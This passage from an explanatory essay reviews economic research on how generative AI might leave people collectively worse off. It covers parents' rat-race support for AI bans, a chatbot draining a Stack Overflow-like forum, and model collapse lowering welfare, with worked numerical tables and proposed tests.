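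Follow-up experiments found little evidence that parents who pay more when others use AI do so because they take its popularity as a sign that it works. Telling parents that more teenagers used AI didn't improve their opinion of its quality or reduce their support for a ban. Bursztyn and colleagues conclude that parents are in a rat race, buying something for their own child that they would rather nobody had.

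That conclusion fits the results, but the parents' explanations are more mixed. According to Chicago Booth's *Parents trapped between circuits*, only 20% of parents who supported a ban but let their child use AI mentioned a fear of falling behind. More than 70% said AI would help in the short run, even if it might do harm later. Some of them may have meant that it would help their child keep up with classmates, and others that it would help their child finish homework faster.

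The information was also selective. The Turkish trial is one of the more negative ones, and students in other trials learned more with AI. Parents who had read about a wider range of results might have been less keen on a ban.

More importantly, the study did not measure the ban's value in dollars. Suppose 57 parents out of 100 would each pay $5 for a world without AI in education, and the other 43 would each need $50 to accept it. A majority wants the ban, but it would make the group $1,865 worse off. If the two amounts were swapped, the ban would make the group $2,635 better off. Researchers could settle which case is closer to the truth by asking the second question from the social media experiments, and they could try it with real stakes in a single school or university.

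Surveys could mislead over time. If adults respond to other people's use as these parents did, they will report more value from AI as it spreads, even if the technology stays the same. Some of the growth in the Stanford valuations could then reflect pressure to keep up.

### A chatbot that empties a forum

AI could also leave people worse off by drawing them away from something they valued. In 1968 the mathematician Dietrich Braess showed that adding a road to a network can make journeys longer, because drivers choose their own fastest route and ignore the delay they cause to others. *Braess's Paradox of Generative AI* (Taitler and Ben-Porat, 2024) looks for the same effect when a chatbot competes with a human forum such as Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions.

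In their model, people choose between the chatbot and the forum in each round. The chatbot becomes less useful the longer it goes without retraining, because its training data doesn't cover recent events or new software. The forum becomes less useful as people leave, because fewer remain to answer questions. People tend to choose whichever was more useful in the previous round. The company that owns the chatbot earns money from its users, pays for each retraining, and picks the most profitable retraining schedule.

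A simple example shows how users can lose. Suppose a newly trained chatbot is worth 3 to each user, and its value halves every round it isn't retrained. The forum is worth 1 if everyone uses it and nothing if nobody does. Everyone tries the chatbot in the first round, then switches only if the other option was better.

| Round | Value of the chatbot that round | Total so far with the chatbot | Total so far with only the forum |
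|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 4.50 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 5.25 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 5.63 | 4 |
| 5 | 0.19 | 5.81 | 5 |
| 6 | 0.09 | 5.91 | 6 |

By the third round, the chatbot is worth less than a full forum. But anyone who goes back alone finds the forum empty, so everyone stays with the chatbot. The company keeps all its users without retraining the chatbot, so it has no reason to pay for retraining. From the sixth round onwards, users have received less total benefit than they would have without the chatbot, and the gap grows by almost 1 every round.

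The loss depends on the company being able to neglect its product without losing its users. In Taitler and Ben-Porat's most detailed example, some people keep using the forum even when the chatbot is better. The company then does best by retraining in seven of 20 rounds, and users end up better off than with the forum alone.

Real AI companies currently look more like the second case. The model includes only one company, but real subscribers often switch providers, as the card data showed. A company that stopped updating its chatbot would probably lose customers to a rival long before those customers had to return to an empty forum. The danger would be greater if one company dominated the market. Taitler and Ben-Porat suggest that a regulator could in that case limit the time between retraining rounds, and they calculate how long it can safely be.

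In another respect the model is too favorable to AI, because it assumes that retraining always restores the chatbot to full quality, even if the forum has been empty for years. Yet Taitler and Ben-Porat describe ChatGPT as learning from the answers on Stack Overflow. If programmers stop writing answers there, the next chatbot has less to learn from, and frequent retraining may not be enough. Companies would have to find the information elsewhere, for instance in software manuals or by having AI run the code and see what happens.

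### When AI learns from its own output

In *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*, Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin (2026) build their model around model collapse, the loss of quality and variety that occurs when developers train an AI model on text produced by earlier ones. The more people use AI to write, the more AI-generated text ends up in the training data.

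People in the model work in pairs on a joint product, such as a report, and share its benefit equally. Each of them can do their part by hand, have AI do it or do nothing. Over time, people copy whichever choice is paying best. A product made entirely by people is worth *b* to each partner, and half of that comes from each partner's work. Working by hand costs *c_h*, and using AI costs a smaller amount, *c_a*. A product made entirely with AI is worth:

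*a = b − m × share of people using AI*

Here *m* is the strength of model collapse. If *m* is zero, AI work is as good as human work no matter how many people use AI.

A person who does a task by hand puts in all the effort, *c_h*, but gets back only *b*/2, so without AI people do the task only if *b* is more than twice *c_h*. Baumann and colleagues find that AI always helps with tasks below that threshold, such as transcribing a meeting, as long as doing them with AI is worth the effort. Nobody was doing these tasks before, so even mediocre AI work is a gain.

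The trouble comes with tasks that people would have done anyway, such as journalism or scientific research. Take *b* = 4.5, *c_h* = 2, *c_a* = 1.5 and *m* = 2, which are values that Baumann and colleagues use in one of their charts. Without AI everyone works by hand and gets 4.5 − 2 = 2.5. The next table shows what happens as AI spreads:

| Share using AI | Value of a product made entirely with AI | Gain to a person who switches to AI | Average payoff |
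|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.50 | 0.50 | 2.50 |
| 12.5% | 4.25 | 0.38 | 2.53 |
| 25% | 4.00 | 0.25 | 2.50 |
| 50% | 3.50 | 0 | 2.25 |

Someone who switches to AI saves 0.5 in effort but bears only half of the loss in quality, since her partner bears the other half. She also ignores her small contribution to making AI worse for everyone. People therefore keep switching until half of them use AI and no one gains by switching. By then the average payoff has fallen by 10%.

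Baumann and colleagues prove that this always happens when a task was worth doing by hand and the outcome is a stable mixture of human and AI work. In a stable mixture, AI users and human workers must be equally well off, or people would still be switching. The human workers put in the same effort as before AI, but some of their partners now contribute worse work, so the human workers are worse off than before, and the AI users must be too.

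If collapse is weak, everyone ends up using AI, and the result depends on whether the saving in effort is larger than the loss in quality. Putting both cases together, AI does harm on tasks that people would have done anyway if:

*m > c_h − c_a*

With the costs above, *m* has to be more than 0.5. At *m* = 0.4 everyone uses AI and gains 0.1.

Habit can make the loss larger. In an extended version of the model, people who use AI for one task must also use it for another. Someone who starts with meeting notes then also uses it for journalism, where the harm can exceed the benefit of using it for the notes. Baumann and colleagues got similar results with weaker habits.

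The paper draws stronger conclusions than its model supports. It says that for any job where it is worth keeping some people, society would be better off without generative AI. Within the model, that is true if the only alternative is unlimited use. But the table shows that the best outcome has one person in eight using AI, so a limit or a small tax on use would be better than a ban. The paper also treats a lasting mixture of human and AI work as a sign that AI is doing harm. Outside the model, the mixture might last because people are better at some parts of the work and AI is better at others.

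The most important assumption is that AI gets worse as more people use it. Since 2022, however, use and ability have risen together. AI-written text may still have done damage, because models might have improved even faster with cleaner data. But developers can weaken the link between use and quality by filtering their training data, continuing to use text from before 2022, or training models on problems where a computer can check the answer. Baumann and colleagues reply that early damage may be hard to see and could build up, and that existing studies probably understate the risk. They may be right, but this is a prediction about *m*, which they haven't measured.

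### What would show that a loss has occurred

These works show that generative AI could make people worse off even if every user benefits from using it, and they state the conditions under which that would happen. None of them shows that the conditions hold. The social media experiments come closest to direct evidence of a collective loss, but they are not about generative AI.

Researchers could test each possibility. For a trap like TikTok's, they could ask AI users the second question from the social media experiments. For the forum, they could compare how long people now take to get a correct answer about newly released software, from any source, with how long it took in 2022. For model collapse, a developer could train two models that differ only in whether their data includes recent AI-written text. If the two performed about equally well, *m* would probably be small for now. Only AI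 companies could easily afford this experiment at full scale, and some may already know the answer.
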